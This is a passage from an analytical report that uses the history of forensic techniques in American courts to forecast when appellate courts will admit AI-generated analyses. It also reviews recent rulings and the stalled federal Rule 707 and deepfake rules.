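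The calculation can include the eight techniques that have a date of first use. Facial recognition has gone 25 years without being adopted by courts. The polygraph has gone 105 years if we count from 1921, when John Larson, a Berkeley police officer, built the first working model (UMass Lowell's *44.493 Issues in Criminal Justice and Technology*).

| Years since first use | Technique approved | Waiting just before (n) | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
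|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DNA profiling | 8 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
| 3 | Risk scores in commitment trials | 7 | 6/7 | 75% |
| 8 | Police radar | 6 | 5/6 | 62.5% |
| 9 | Fingerprints | 5 | 4/5 | 50% |
| 11 | Photographs | 4 | 3/4 | 37.5% |
| 12 | Breath testing | 3 | 2/3 | 25% |

Courts had approved half the techniques by year 9, and a quarter still lacked approval after year 12. The estimated share without approval then stays at 25% because no further approvals occurred.

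With these data the formula gives the same answer as dividing two by eight, because both unapproved techniques went longer without approval than any of the approved ones did. The formula becomes useful when a newer technique joins the list, since recording it as a refusal would make the estimate too pessimistic and leaving it out would make it too optimistic. Suppose police began using some tool in 2021 and no appeals court had approved it by 2026. The formula would count it as waiting at years 1 and 3, then drop it at year 5. The share unapproved at year 9 would be 52%, and the median would move to 11 years.

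Treating the polygraph as still waiting is debatable. Read literally, the milestone was met after 54 years, with New Mexico's 1975 ruling. But that ruling is nearly unique, and at least one legislature banned polygraph evidence even where both sides had agreed to the test, according to Constitutional Rights Foundation's *DNA, Lie Detector, and Voiceprint Evidence*. Counting New Mexico would leave the first 53 years of the curve unchanged and then drop it to zero, because the polygraph is the only technique left by then. The far end of the curve is therefore almost useless for forecasting.

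The formula assumes that a censored technique has the same prospects as the others still waiting, which is doubtful for facial recognition because prosecutors rarely offer it as evidence. Appeals courts have dealt with it mainly in disputes over disclosure. In August 2025, for example, a Maryland court reversed a conviction because the state had not properly disclosed a facial recognition search that it never meant to use at trial (EDRM's *Criminal Conviction Reversed After State Failed to Timely & Fully Disclose*). In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that an uncorroborated match cannot justify an arrest (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). That ruling also leaves admissibility open. Without facial recognition, the share unapproved after year 12 falls from 25% to 14%, and the median stays at 9 years.

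### How many techniques won approval, and how many kept it

Techniques without a date of first use can still count towards the share ever approved. Appellate courts approved ten of the thirteen techniques with a known outcome. The exceptions are facial recognition, brain scans and, if we disregard New Mexico's ruling, the polygraph. Bullet lead is left out because the date of any appellate approval is unknown.

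Courts approved 10 of the 13 techniques, or 77%. A common correction for small samples adds half a success and half a failure, giving (k + 0.5)/(n + 1), where k is the number approved and n the number of techniques. This lowers the share to 10.5/14, or 75%. The correction matters more for tiny groups. Neither of the two lie detection techniques won general approval, but a forecast of 0% for the next one would be overconfident, and the formula gives 17%. Adding bullet lead would change the overall corrected figure to 77% if an appeals court ever approved it and 70% if not. Counting the polygraph as approved, without adding bullet lead, would raise the figure from 75% to 82%.

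Approval rarely lasted without some restriction.

| Technique | Approved | Restricted | Years | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA profiling | 1988 | 1989 | 1 | Courts excluded some matches and statistics |
| Risk scores in commitment trials | By 2001 | 2002 | 1 | An Illinois panel refused them, in a decision vacated in 2005 |
| DNA mixture software | 2012 | 2016 | 4 | A New York judge excluded a result for lack of local validation |
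| Voice spectrograms | 1967 | 1974 | 7 | A federal appeals court found no general acceptance |
| Photographs | 1860 | 1877 | 17 | Texas limited photographs of disputed documents |
| Police radar | 1955 | 1978 | 23 | Wisconsin required more proof for moving radar |
| Breath testing | 1950 | 1984 | 34 | New Jersey set conditions to prevent radio interference |
| Bite marks | 1975 | 2016 | 41 | A Texas commission called for a moratorium |
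| Fingerprints | 1911 | 2005 | 94 | Massachusetts excluded matches that combined partial prints |

At least nine of the ten approved techniques were later restricted, and the median time to restriction was 17 years. The corrected share is 86% if X-rays were never restricted. But most of the restrictions were narrow. Only voice spectrograms and bite marks clearly lost much of their standing, which gives a corrected share of 23%. Forecasting whether a court will restrict a technique is therefore very different from forecasting whether courts will stop admitting it.

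Courts can also reject a particular result from a technique they generally accept. In Murray v. State (1997), the Florida Supreme Court reversed a murder conviction because the trial judge should not have admitted the DNA evidence.

### How much the results change

Removing any one of the six approved techniques moves their median lag only to 8 or 9 years. Removing any one of the full eight gives a Kaplan–Meier median of 9 or 11 years. Counting radar's lag from 1949, when police began issuing tickets with it, gives a median of 7.5 years for the six, and counting from the earliest police use anywhere in the world gives 10. DNA mixture software has no firm date of first use, but any lag under eight years would bring the median to 8.

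That stability is misleading because every version uses nearly the same cases. If the eight techniques in the Kaplan–Meier table were a random sample from a larger population, the population's median wait would lie between the sample's second-shortest and second-longest waits unless at least seven of the eight waits fell on the same side of the median. The chance of such a lopsided sample is 18 in 256, or 7%. The second-shortest wait is 3 years and the second-longest is at least 25, so a 93% confidence interval for the median runs from 3 years to 25 or more.

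How a technique enters the legal system makes a bigger difference.

| Route | Cases | Years from first use |
|---|---|---|
| Witness testimony at trial | The six approved techniques | 1 to 12, to appellate approval |
| Statute | Breath tests in Indiana; DNA in Maryland | 1 and 2, to the statute |
| Investigative lead | Facial recognition | More than 25, with no approval |
| Relaxed proceedings | Risk scores at parole and sentencing | 76, to appellate approval |

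Statutes are the fastest route in the table, but it includes only legislatures that acted, so it may overstate their speed. Indiana had unusual help with breath tests because Harger had helped draft the model law it adopted in 1939 (Indiana Legal Archive's *Drunkenness*). According to *DNA Fingerprinting* (1991), the state later passed a statute that allowed DNA evidence without an expert first vouching for the method.

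Adding the 76-year lag for parole and sentencing scores to the six trial lags raises the mean from about 7 years to 17. The median rises only from 8.5 to 9, which is a good reason to use medians here.

Approval appears to have come faster over time. In order of first use, the six lags are 11, 9, 12, 8, 1 and 3 years, and the later technique was faster in 12 of the 15 possible pairs. A decline at least that consistent appears in 49 of the 720 possible orderings, so it would have about a 7% chance of occurring if dates and lags were unrelated. But the comparison includes only techniques that won approval, and a slow technique from recent decades would not have had time to do so. With facial recognition added, the later technique is faster in 12 of 21 pairs, which is close to half. The apparent speed-up depends mostly on DNA profiling and commitment scores, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that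 it will continue.

### The effect of choosing famous cases

The milestone table leaves out techniques that courts quietly refused once or twice, so it probably overstates the approval rate.

*Andrews v. State of Florida* (1988), the Florida Court of Appeal opinion that first approved DNA evidence, offers a rough check because it reviews how courts had treated other new methods. Six of those methods are not in the milestone table. Courts had accepted microscopic hair comparison, a gunshot residue test and a method of typing dried bloodstains. They had rejected truth serum, testimony from witnesses whose memories had been refreshed under hypnosis, and chromosome variant analysis.

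The judges' list gives a rate of three in six, or 50%, compared with 75% for the milestone table. Pooling the two lists gives 68%. The judges' list isn't a random sample either, and a refusal in one state does not rule out approval in another. Still, its lower rate suggests that 75% is too high for an obscure technique.

### For and against reference classes

*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) repeats a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman about planning a school curriculum. He and his colleagues expected to finish it in 18 to 30 months. One of them, who knew of similar teams, then recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had all needed at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The colleague had known about both the failures and the completion times all along but had not thought to use them.

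Forecasters call an estimate based on the details of a case the inside view and an estimate based on similar cases the outside view. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) argues that the outside view is much more likely to be realistic when both are applied with equal skill. *Policy and Planning* says that forecasts based on reference classes have proved more accurate than conventional ones, and notes that the American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005 as an addition to traditional techniques. Both claims come from advocates of the method, but there is other support. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) cites research in which training that included base rates improved forecasters' performance. The prompt for AI forecasters in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) also includes an instruction to start from the base rate.

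That evidence comes mostly from fields with far more data than the history of forensic technology. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) compared 43 expert forecasts of Amazon's sales growth with the growth of 1,073 similar firms. The forecasts differed from this outside view, which the study treats as a reason for the experts to check their optimism, not as proof that they were wrong. The spread of past results across more than a thousand firms is informative in itself, whereas eight court histories give only a rough idea of the spread.

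The outside view can also miss an outcome with no precedent, as *Delusion and Deception* concedes. And people tend to choose comparisons that come easily to mind, a bias that the 2021 sales study found in earlier work that used hand-picked analogies. A list of famous forensic techniques could have the same bias.

Even a perfect list would not solve the reference class problem. A single event, such as courts adopting a new program that identifies speakers from recordings, belongs to many classes with different base rates.

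| Reference class | Approved on appeal | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| All techniques with a known outcome | 10 of 13 | 75% |
| Techniques for identifying a person from traces or images | 5 of 6 | 79% |
| Techniques that depend on computer analysis | 1 of 3 | 38% |
| Techniques for comparing voices | 1 of 1 | 75% |

All four classes are reasonable, and no formula can determine which one to use. In the narrower classes, a single case can change the rate substantially. If the 1967 ruling that approved voice spectrograms had been the only ruling on them, and had gone the other way, the last row would show 25%. The computer class includes DNA mixture software, facial recognition and brain scans, which have little in common except that they all use computers.

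The best response is to calculate base rates for several reference classes and treat the differences between them as part of the uncertainty. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes the outside view as moving a forecaster's best guess towards the class average and widening the range around it. For courtroom technology, the case for widening the range is stronger than the case for any particular average. A forecaster who is 95% sure that a new technique will win approval within two years should be much less sure, since only one of the eight techniques with a known date of first use did so.

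## Where AI-generated evidence stands now

American courts have started ruling on AI output, but the decisions are few and most come from trial judges. In the best-known ones, judges usually rejected the AI output because nobody could explain it or show that it was reliable. A federal rule for such evidence has been in preparation since 2023. The earliest it could take effect is about December 2029, and it may never be adopted.

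AI causes two separate problems for courts. The first is reliability. Output that everyone agrees came from AI, such as a program's estimate of how similar two artworks are, may be wrong, so a judge has to ask how reliable it is. The second is authenticity, meaning whether an item is what the party offering it says it is. This is the issue with suspected deepfakes, which are recordings or documents that someone made with AI and passed off as real.

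The table sorts the main rulings on acknowledged AI output by the part the AI played.

| Role of the AI | Case | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used by an expert | *Matter of Weber* (2024) | New York trial court | Calculation rejected |
| Used by an expert | *Jackson v. NuVasive* (2025) | Federal trial court, Delaware | Testimony excluded |
| Used by an expert | *Kohls v. Ellison* | Federal trial court | Declaration excluded |
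| Used by an expert | *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025) | Federal trial court, New York | Testimony allowed |
| Possibly used to compile records, no expert | *United States v. Gogic* (2025) | Federal trial court, New York | Excluded without further proof |
| Enhanced a video | *State v. Puloka* (2024) | Washington trial court | Video excluded |
| Depicted a victim at sentencing | *State v. Horcasitas* (2026) | Arizona Court of Appeals | Sentence vacated |

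### Experts who used AI

An expert who relies on AI must show that it is reliable, as with any other method. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the federal evidence rules, has collected several cases in which experts could not show this.

*Matter of Weber* was a dispute over a trust in Saratoga County, New York. An expert had used Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to cross-check his calculation of damages. He could not remember what he had typed, say which sources Copilot had used, or explain how it worked. The court tried Copilot itself and got a different figure each time it entered the same question. It also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and the reply recommended having experts verify them. In October 2024 the court rejected the expert's calculations, having found no evidence that Copilot was reliable either in general or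 for this purpose. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), the court also found nothing to show that AI-generated evidence is generally accepted, as New York's Frye test requires.

The varying figures were a fair reason for doubt, but the chatbot's answer about its own reliability should not have counted as another, because a chatbot can produce a cautious or confident answer even if no one has measured its accuracy.

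In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, a damages expert used two commercial tools to score eight patents. He could not explain how one of them, Derwent, calculated its scores. He understood the other, IPLytics, which its makers advertise as AI-powered, but he gave all its factors equal weight without saying why. One factor was the number of inventors named on a patent, which the judge called a "dubious" guide to the patent's value. The expert therefore had to both understand the software and connect its output to the question in the case.

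In *Kohls v. Ellison*, the judge excluded a declaration by an expert who had drafted parts of it with an AI tool and had not noticed that some of the citations were invented. In *Ferlito*, an engineer with decades of experience concluded that a splitting maul, a heavy axe for splitting logs, had a defective design. He asked ChatGPT to confirm his conclusion only after he had finished his report. The judge saw "little risk" that this had damaged his method and let him testify.

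*Ferlito* is weak evidence that courts will accept AI analysis. The engineer's opinion did not depend on ChatGPT, so the judge never had to decide whether ChatGPT was reliable, and the case should not be recorded as a first admission. The rejections are also unrepresentative, because lawyers and rule-makers picked out cases where something had gone wrong. If an expert uses AI without mentioning it, or the opponent doesn't object, there is no ruling to collect.

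### Output with no expert behind it

When no expert testifies, judges tend to rely on Rule 901(b)(9), which requires evidence that a process "produces an accurate result" and is much easier to satisfy than Rule 702.

*United States v. Gafford*, a 2025 federal appeal, shows how little a court can require before admitting evidence from a device. A woman named Karen suspected that someone was taking her mail, so she put an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an envelope addressed to her own home and followed it to Gafford's residence. At trial, Gafford objected that Karen could not say how an AirTag works. She had earlier tested the device by mailing it to her brother, and it had arrived. The Eighth Circuit held that her testimony was enough.

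Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, considers *Gafford* the kind of case that needs a stricter rule. But the comparison with AI is loose, because an AirTag reports its location, which people can easily check, and does not draw conclusions that would otherwise require an expert.

The judge in *Gogic* reached a strict result under existing rules. Federal prosecutors in a drug-trafficking case had spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted from Sky ECC, an encrypted messaging service. Defence experts said whoever prepared the spreadsheets had probably used AI and had modified the data several times. The prosecution offered only a certificate saying the files came from an electronic storage medium. The judge found this did not establish where the information came from or whether it was accurate, and excluded the spreadsheets unless prosecutors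 could show more. Capra thinks relying on such rulings is risky, because authentication rules are not really about reliability and another judge could easily have accepted the certificate.

### Enhanced video

In *State v. Puloka*, a Washington murder case, the defence wanted jurors to see a phone video that AI software had sharpened. The trial judge excluded it in 2024. As in *Weber*, the court applied the Frye test and found no evidence of general acceptance.

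Lawyers have long used ordinary software to brighten pictures or remove background noise. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney explain in *Generative AI as Courtroom Evidence* (2025), an article excerpted by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, that generative AI may add pixels that were not in the original recording. The result can look as real as the original but be a less reliable record of what happened. An enhanced face or weapon might therefore be partly generated by the program.

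Feigenson and Carney expect courts to be more relaxed about AI-made charts, diagrams and animations that only illustrate a witness's testimony, because whether a court allows them does not depend on how they were made. Photographs also entered American courts as aids to testimony, so juries may first see AI-made images regularly as illustrations.

### The Arizona sentencing video

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in 2021 and was later convicted of manslaughter. At the sentencing in 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother addressed the court and told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness". Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the video's opening, which identified the likeness as a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI".

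Arizona gives victims' families wide freedom in how they make victim statements. NPR's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* reports that ten people spoke in support of Pelkey. The family wanted the maximum sentence, and the prosecution asked for nine years. PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) reports that Judge Lang told the family they had "allowed Chris to speak from his heart as you saw it", and then imposed the maximum of ten and a half years.

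Horcasitas appealed. The state and the family argued that the video was clearly labelled as the work of the victim's sister and was no different from other videos that families show at sentencing (Mealey's, *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal*, 2026). On 30 September 2026, three appeal judges left the conviction in place but threw out the sentence.

The appeals court found that the video was unreliable and that the sentencing judge had relied on it, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. Krasean and Wong (2026), in *Arizona manslaughter sentencing vacated due to use of AI 'victim impact statement'*, add that the court considered the video prejudicial. Horcasitas will have a new sentencing hearing. The ruling came just under 17 months after he appealed. The judges noted that no earlier Arizona case had dealt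 with an AI depiction of a victim.

The decision matters because courts have usually been least strict about evidence at sentencing. Wisconsin's supreme court let judges keep seeing COMPAS scores with a warning attached, while the Arizona court ordered a new hearing. But the Arizona ruling is a poor guide to how the state's courts would treat a program that measures something. Such a program could at least have a known error rate, whereas the video presented words that Pelkey never said, and no test could show whether he would have said them.

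### What proposed Rule 707 would require

The committee behind proposed Rule 707 began studying AI in autumn 2023. A year later its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, called unexplained machine output "a real problem" that would grow, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*. In May 2025 the committee recommended releasing a draft for public comment. Its parent body, the Standing Committee, agreed in June, and the draft came out in August. After two hearings and a comment period that closed in February 2026, the committee rewrote the draft.

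| | Draft of August 2025 | Draft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert | Only the products of AI offered without an expert |
| Standard | The requirements of Rule 702, by cross-reference | The same requirements, written out |
| Is an expert needed? | Not formally, though notes added in November 2025 said that proof would be difficult without one | Ordinarily yes, with other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
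| Warning the other side | Left to the existing rules on experts | Required |
| Exemption in the text | Simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers | Facts open to judicial notice |

Both drafts apply to a conclusion only if a person offering it would have to be an expert. Nicole Owens, a federal defender, gave the committee an example involving Cellebrite, a tool that copies the contents of phones. An exact copy may need no expert, but if police then use an AI tool to work out from the copy who knows whom, that conclusion should have to pass a reliability test. The new draft would not cover distances from Google Maps, because courts already take judicial notice of them.

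The committee considered three versions in May 2026. The first always required an expert to establish reliability before the judge, and the third also required one at trial. Members preferred the second, which appears in the table. Under that version, a judge could hear from an expert before trial and then let the jury see the output with nobody to cross-examine. The notes suggest that the judge then consider telling jurors that machine output can be wrong. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* also asks whether anyone can properly test such evidence at trial without an expert to question.

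The notes also tell judges to ask whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, and whether others can reproduce the result. Judges should also consider whether outsiders have evaluated the system and whether the other side can access it.

### Explanation or testing

Scholars disagree about what to do when nobody can explain how a system reached its answer. In *Machines Like Me* (2024), Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito argue that a judge must be able to follow the steps from a system's design to its conclusion. They say that accepting a neural network's "match" without that means accepting a result with no confirmed method behind it, which Daubert forbids. They describe a program that often told huskies from wolves correctly, but had learned to do it by looking for snow in the picture rather than the animals'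 features.

Feigenson and Carney think good independent testing can replace a full explanation. They borrow a question from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who asked whether people would rather fly in an untried aircraft with a detailed explanation of its safety or in one that had made 100 safe flights.

Under the revised notes to Rule 707, a judge should usually exclude a system's output if nobody can explain how the system produced it, but validation studies that show a low error rate can overcome that problem. This seems sensible, since courts have accepted DNA software on test results without seeing its code. However, the test conditions have to resemble those of the case. The husky program would pass any test that used similar photographs but fail when the snow was in the wrong place. For generative AI the point is still mostly theoretical, because Feigenson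 and Carney found no published tests that would satisfy Daubert.

### Whether there is a problem to solve yet

The committee received 59 written comments on Rule 707. Three supported it outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Totals of more than 70 comments probably include the 15 on a companion proposal about defendants' past convictions.

Supporters of the rule say that parties are already offering AI output without experts. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that this is happening especially in criminal cases, and Owens said that federal defenders are seeing it too. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule in February 2026 as a way to stop parties from using AI to avoid the checks that apply to human experts.

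The Justice Department would prefer not to have Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said the problem had yet to appear in court and that judges could already demand an expert when they needed one. She also worried that the rule would cover many familiar tools that combine AI with other technology. Lexvisio (2026) reports that some public comments predicted too much litigation over side issues. One submission to the January hearings (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026) called for standards written for machines instead of those designed for human experts. Capra answered that AI would then face different standards depending on whether an expert testified.

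Other critics feared the rule would do harm. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the first draft would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence, and called it "not ready for primetime". A related complaint was that the rule would let AI evidence in without an expert. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who advised the committee, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

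The opponents are right that the published cases are thin. *Gafford* was about a tracking device that might not even count as AI under the new draft, and the judge in *Gogic* excluded the evidence anyway. A third case on Capra's list was a civil suit over a wrongful arrest, with no ruling on admissibility. But reported cases don't include evidence that nobody challenged, and a defence lawyer with no clear rule to cite has less reason to object. Roth's argument is also hard to answer, because it would be odd to test an AI tool strictly when an expert vouches for it and barely at all when nobody does.

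In May 2026 the committee unanimously postponed a decision until it had heard from technical experts and trial lawyers. The meeting to hear from them was set for 15 October in Boston, and its agenda included whether the country needed the rule. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. The reasons it gave included the burden on lawyers, the speed of the technology and the difficulty of defining AI. The Standing Committee next meets on 5 January 2027.

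### Recordings that may be fake

A party offering a video normally needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find it genuine. Testimony from a witness who recognises the people in the video usually meets this standard. Such testimony offers little protection against deepfakes, because a good deepfake also shows recognisable people.

Under the committee's working draft of Rule 901(c), the party challenging an item would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated it with generative AI. Merely calling it a deepfake would not be enough. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Shapiro asked how anyone could meet the first requirement if the best fakes are undetectable. Capra replied that other clues might help, such as which device a file came from.

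Courts have disagreed about deepfake claims under the present rules. A New York appeals court excluded a video because it might be a deepfake, though a dissent objected that the majority had shifted the burden of proof. A federal court in Virginia accepted a witness's testimony that a video was authentic, despite a credible challenge. In a third case, a man accused of sexual assault said the video of him was fake, and the court left the question to the jury.

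Disputes over deepfakes still appear to be rare in federal courts. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed all federal trial judges, and 931 (45%) replied. Of those, 15 (1.6%) had encountered a deepfake issue. A narrow majority of the others still wanted the rules to address deepfakes. The survey could count only the fakes that someone had questioned, and it did not ask how often parties offer acknowledged AI output, so it provides little evidence about the need for Rule 707.

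One survey reply described fabricated recordings that had led to a person's indictment. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, traced the case to Texas, where an informant had supplied the recordings. Nobody has established that AI produced them. The case is still a reason for caution about the survey's low figure, because the public record contains no sign that a forensic examination caught the fake.

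According to the law firm Baker Botts, the committee has studied Rule 901(c) over six meetings without publishing it. The committee has planned to keep a finished text in reserve in case deepfakes become common.

### How long rule-making takes

A federal evidence rule goes through the advisory committee, the Standing Committee and public comment, then both committees again. It then needs approval from the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, and from the Supreme Court, after which Congress can block it. Furman said that even if the committee published Rule 901(c) in summer 2026, it could not take effect until December 2028. On the same timetable, a draft published in summer 2027 would take effect in December 2029. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) gave a consistent estimate in May 2026, putting Rule 707 more than three years away.

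| Change | Starting point | In force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability requirements in Rule 702 | *Daubert*, June 1993 | December 2000 | About 7.5 years |
| "More likely than not" in Rule 702 | Supreme Court ruling, 1987 | December 2023 | 36 years |
| The same standard for admissibility in general | Supreme Court ruling, 1987 | Not by 2026 | At least 39 years |
| Rule 707 on AI output | Start of study, autumn 2023 | December 2029 at the earliest | At least 6 years |

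The first three rows begin with a Supreme Court decision that judges had to follow immediately, so the wait for new wording did less damage than it seems from the numbers. No such decision exists for AI output, so each trial judge has to adapt the existing rules until there is one or a new rule passes.

A proposal can also fail late in the process. In May 2026 the committee voted 7 to 2 to make it harder for prosecutors to use a defendant's past convictions. The Justice Department was in favour, and almost every public comment had been supportive. The Judicial Conference's executive arm then intervened and the department withdrew its support, according to Law360's *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag*. Rule 707 has had far more opposition from the start.

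### States and other countries

State courts can act without a federal rule. *Weber* and *Puloka* show that judges in Frye states can already exclude AI output because nobody has shown general acceptance. But states often copy the federal rules, so shelving Rule 707 would also leave them without a model. Furman expects deepfakes to turn up more often in state courts, for example in family cases.

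Ontario is further along than the federal courts. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that a committee under Justice Peter Lauwers has sent draft rules for civil cases to the province's attorney general, and that revised wording is due in November 2026. Under the draft, a court could require anyone offering evidence they acknowledge is AI-generated to identify the system, its training data and the prompts, and to show that it is valid and reliable. As Wilbur describes it, this would apply whether or not an expert testifies, unlike Rule 707.

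Prompts caused particular difficulty. Lauwers gives the example of asking an AI tool to compare an employee's productivity, or *lack* of productivity, with that of colleagues. The two requests could produce quite different reports. Prompts can also reveal a lawyer's strategy, which may be privileged. Under the draft, parties could keep their prompts private, but the judge might then refuse the evidence. This approach is a practical response to the problem in *Weber*, where the expert could not say what he had typed.

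Ontario would also be stricter about deepfakes. Once a court finds that an item is undisclosed AI-generated material, it would presume the item inadmissible.

International criminal courts face the same problem with less settled rules. In *When Tech Disrupts Faster than Rules Adapt* (2025), Rewald and Simon propose an "explainable-enough" standard for these courts. Investigators would record the tools they used and make their method as repeatable as the technology allows. The amount of explanation required would vary with the type of evidence.

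## Making a forecast for AI-generated analyses

By the end of 2030, an American high court will probably have approved a machine-learning analysis presented by an expert, but a federal rule on AI evidence will probably not have taken effect. The table gives forecasts made on 5 December 2026. The starting rates come from earlier techniques and rule changes. The ranges show how much each forecast could reasonably change with other comparisons or adjustments.

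| Event by 31 December 2030 | Starting rate | Forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high court upholds a machine-learning analysis offered through an expert | 28% | 75% | 60–85% |
| A high court upholds one offered without an expert | 6% | 20% | 10–35% |
| Any appeals court upholds an expert's reliance on a general-purpose chatbot | 25% | 40% | 20–60% |
| A federal evidence rule on AI takes effect | 50% | 12% | 5–20% |
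| A state statute makes an AI device's results admissible | 10% | 25% | 10–45% |

### What would count

A high court here means a federal appeals court or a state's highest court. The opponent must have objected at trial that the analysis was unreliable, and the high court must hold that the trial judge was right, or at least entitled, to admit it. A ruling that any error in admitting it was harmless doesn't count.

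In this forecast, a machine-learning analysis is a conclusion from a system that learned its rules from training data, and it counts only if the court's opinion describes the system that way. The draft of Rule 707 defines AI far more broadly, as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people set. Under that definition, the first event has arguably happened already, since federal appeals courts approved STRmix in 2021 and TrueAllele in 2026. Programmers wrote explicit rules for both, so neither counts here.

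For the second event, the conclusion must require expert testimony if a person offered it. Translations, transcripts and location readings don't count, so the AirTag in *Gafford* is excluded. For the third, the expert's opinion must depend on the chatbot's output. *Ferlito* is already excluded as a trial ruling, and it also fails this test because the judge found that the engineer "did not rely on ChatGPT", as Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Experts Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* notes.

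A federal rule counts if its text refers to AI or machine-generated evidence. A statute counts if it admits results from a named AI-based device or type of device without requiring expert testimony that the technology works.

None of the AI rulings described so far meets these criteria, and only events after 5 December 2026 count. A forecaster should still search for earlier approvals, especially in state courts and state codes, because an overlooked one would be good evidence that another is coming.

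### How AI differs from earlier techniques

Each common argument that courts will treat AI differently has a historical case on its side and another against it.

| Argument | Case that supports it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster, because capability is improving rapidly | Laser speed guns, refused in 1996 and accepted in 1998 after new tests | Facial recognition, which improved but stayed an investigative lead |
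| Faster, because private parties will offer it in civil cases | X-rays, which injured plaintiffs got admitted in many states within nine years | Plaintiffs' experts in the 1990s, who lost nearly two-thirds of federal challenges |
| Faster, because experts already use the tools | Risk scores in commitment trials | The polygraph, despite more than 400,000 Defense Department tests |
| Slower, because models change between test and trial | New York's own DNA mixture software, which needed a fresh hearing | The switch to short tandem repeats in DNA testing, which courts accepted almost unanimously |
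| Slower, because open-ended tasks have no stable error rate | Brain-scan lie detection | Bite marks, admitted with no error rate at all |
| Slower, because companies keep model weights secret | Cellmark's DNA results, rejected in Minnesota in 1989 | TrueAllele, approved in 2012 with its code secret |
| Slower, because Rule 702 is stricter | *US v. Graham*, where the judge limited an examiner's wording | Fingerprints, which nearly forty judges admitted after Daubert |

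The strongest argument that courts will adopt AI evidence quickly is that experts already use the tools. Morvillo Abramowitz's *AI Takes the Stand* says that most AI-generated evidence enters court through experts, and its examples include programs that trace cryptocurrency or flag odd entries in billing data. An accountant who uses such a program can point to ordinary professional practice, as the psychologists in the commitment trials did. Rising capability matters less than it might seem, because a judge needs to know how often a system is wrong on the task in the case. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, but someone still has to measure its error rate on that task.

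The lack of a stable error rate is the best argument for delay, and it applies mainly to chatbots. A program that does one fixed task can have an error rate, but a chatbot's answer depends on how someone phrases the request. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026), whose title comes from an expert's prompts, reported that the expert used ChatGPT to write a report defending 3M in a $61 million lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people. Testing ChatGPT's general accuracy would not help much in judging its answer to a request like that. *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (CBS News, 2026) reported that an expert's use of ChatGPT later backfired at trial, probably in the same case.

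Opponents may not always get to see the prompts. In October 2026 a federal judge in Nevada ordered one side in an excessive-force case to disclose the case summaries ChatGPT had written for its expert. The judge protected the expert's questions and prompts, and the use of ChatGPT to draft a report, according to Mealey's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If other courts follow that ruling, chatbot evidence will be easier to admit and opponents will find it harder to test.

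Model changes also cause a practical problem, because a company may withdraw the model an expert used before an appeal ends. The Arizona appeal over the AI victim video took about 17 months. The notes to draft Rule 707 tell judges to ask what records a system keeps, and some users will have none. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) describes a Justice Department memo of 3 December 2026 that discusses zero data retention, under which the AI provider doesn't store prompts or outputs. The memo tells prosecutors to consider whether a company's records reliably show what people told an AI system and what it did. It doesn't address admissibility or require companies to keep records, but companies that keep better logs because of it will have more to show a judge.

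Secrecy will probably delay the use of AI-generated analyses more often than it gets them excluded, as it has with earlier software. Drug & Device Law (2026) predicts that parties will fight over access to algorithms and training data, and that developers will resist disclosure by claiming trade secrets.

### Validation studies

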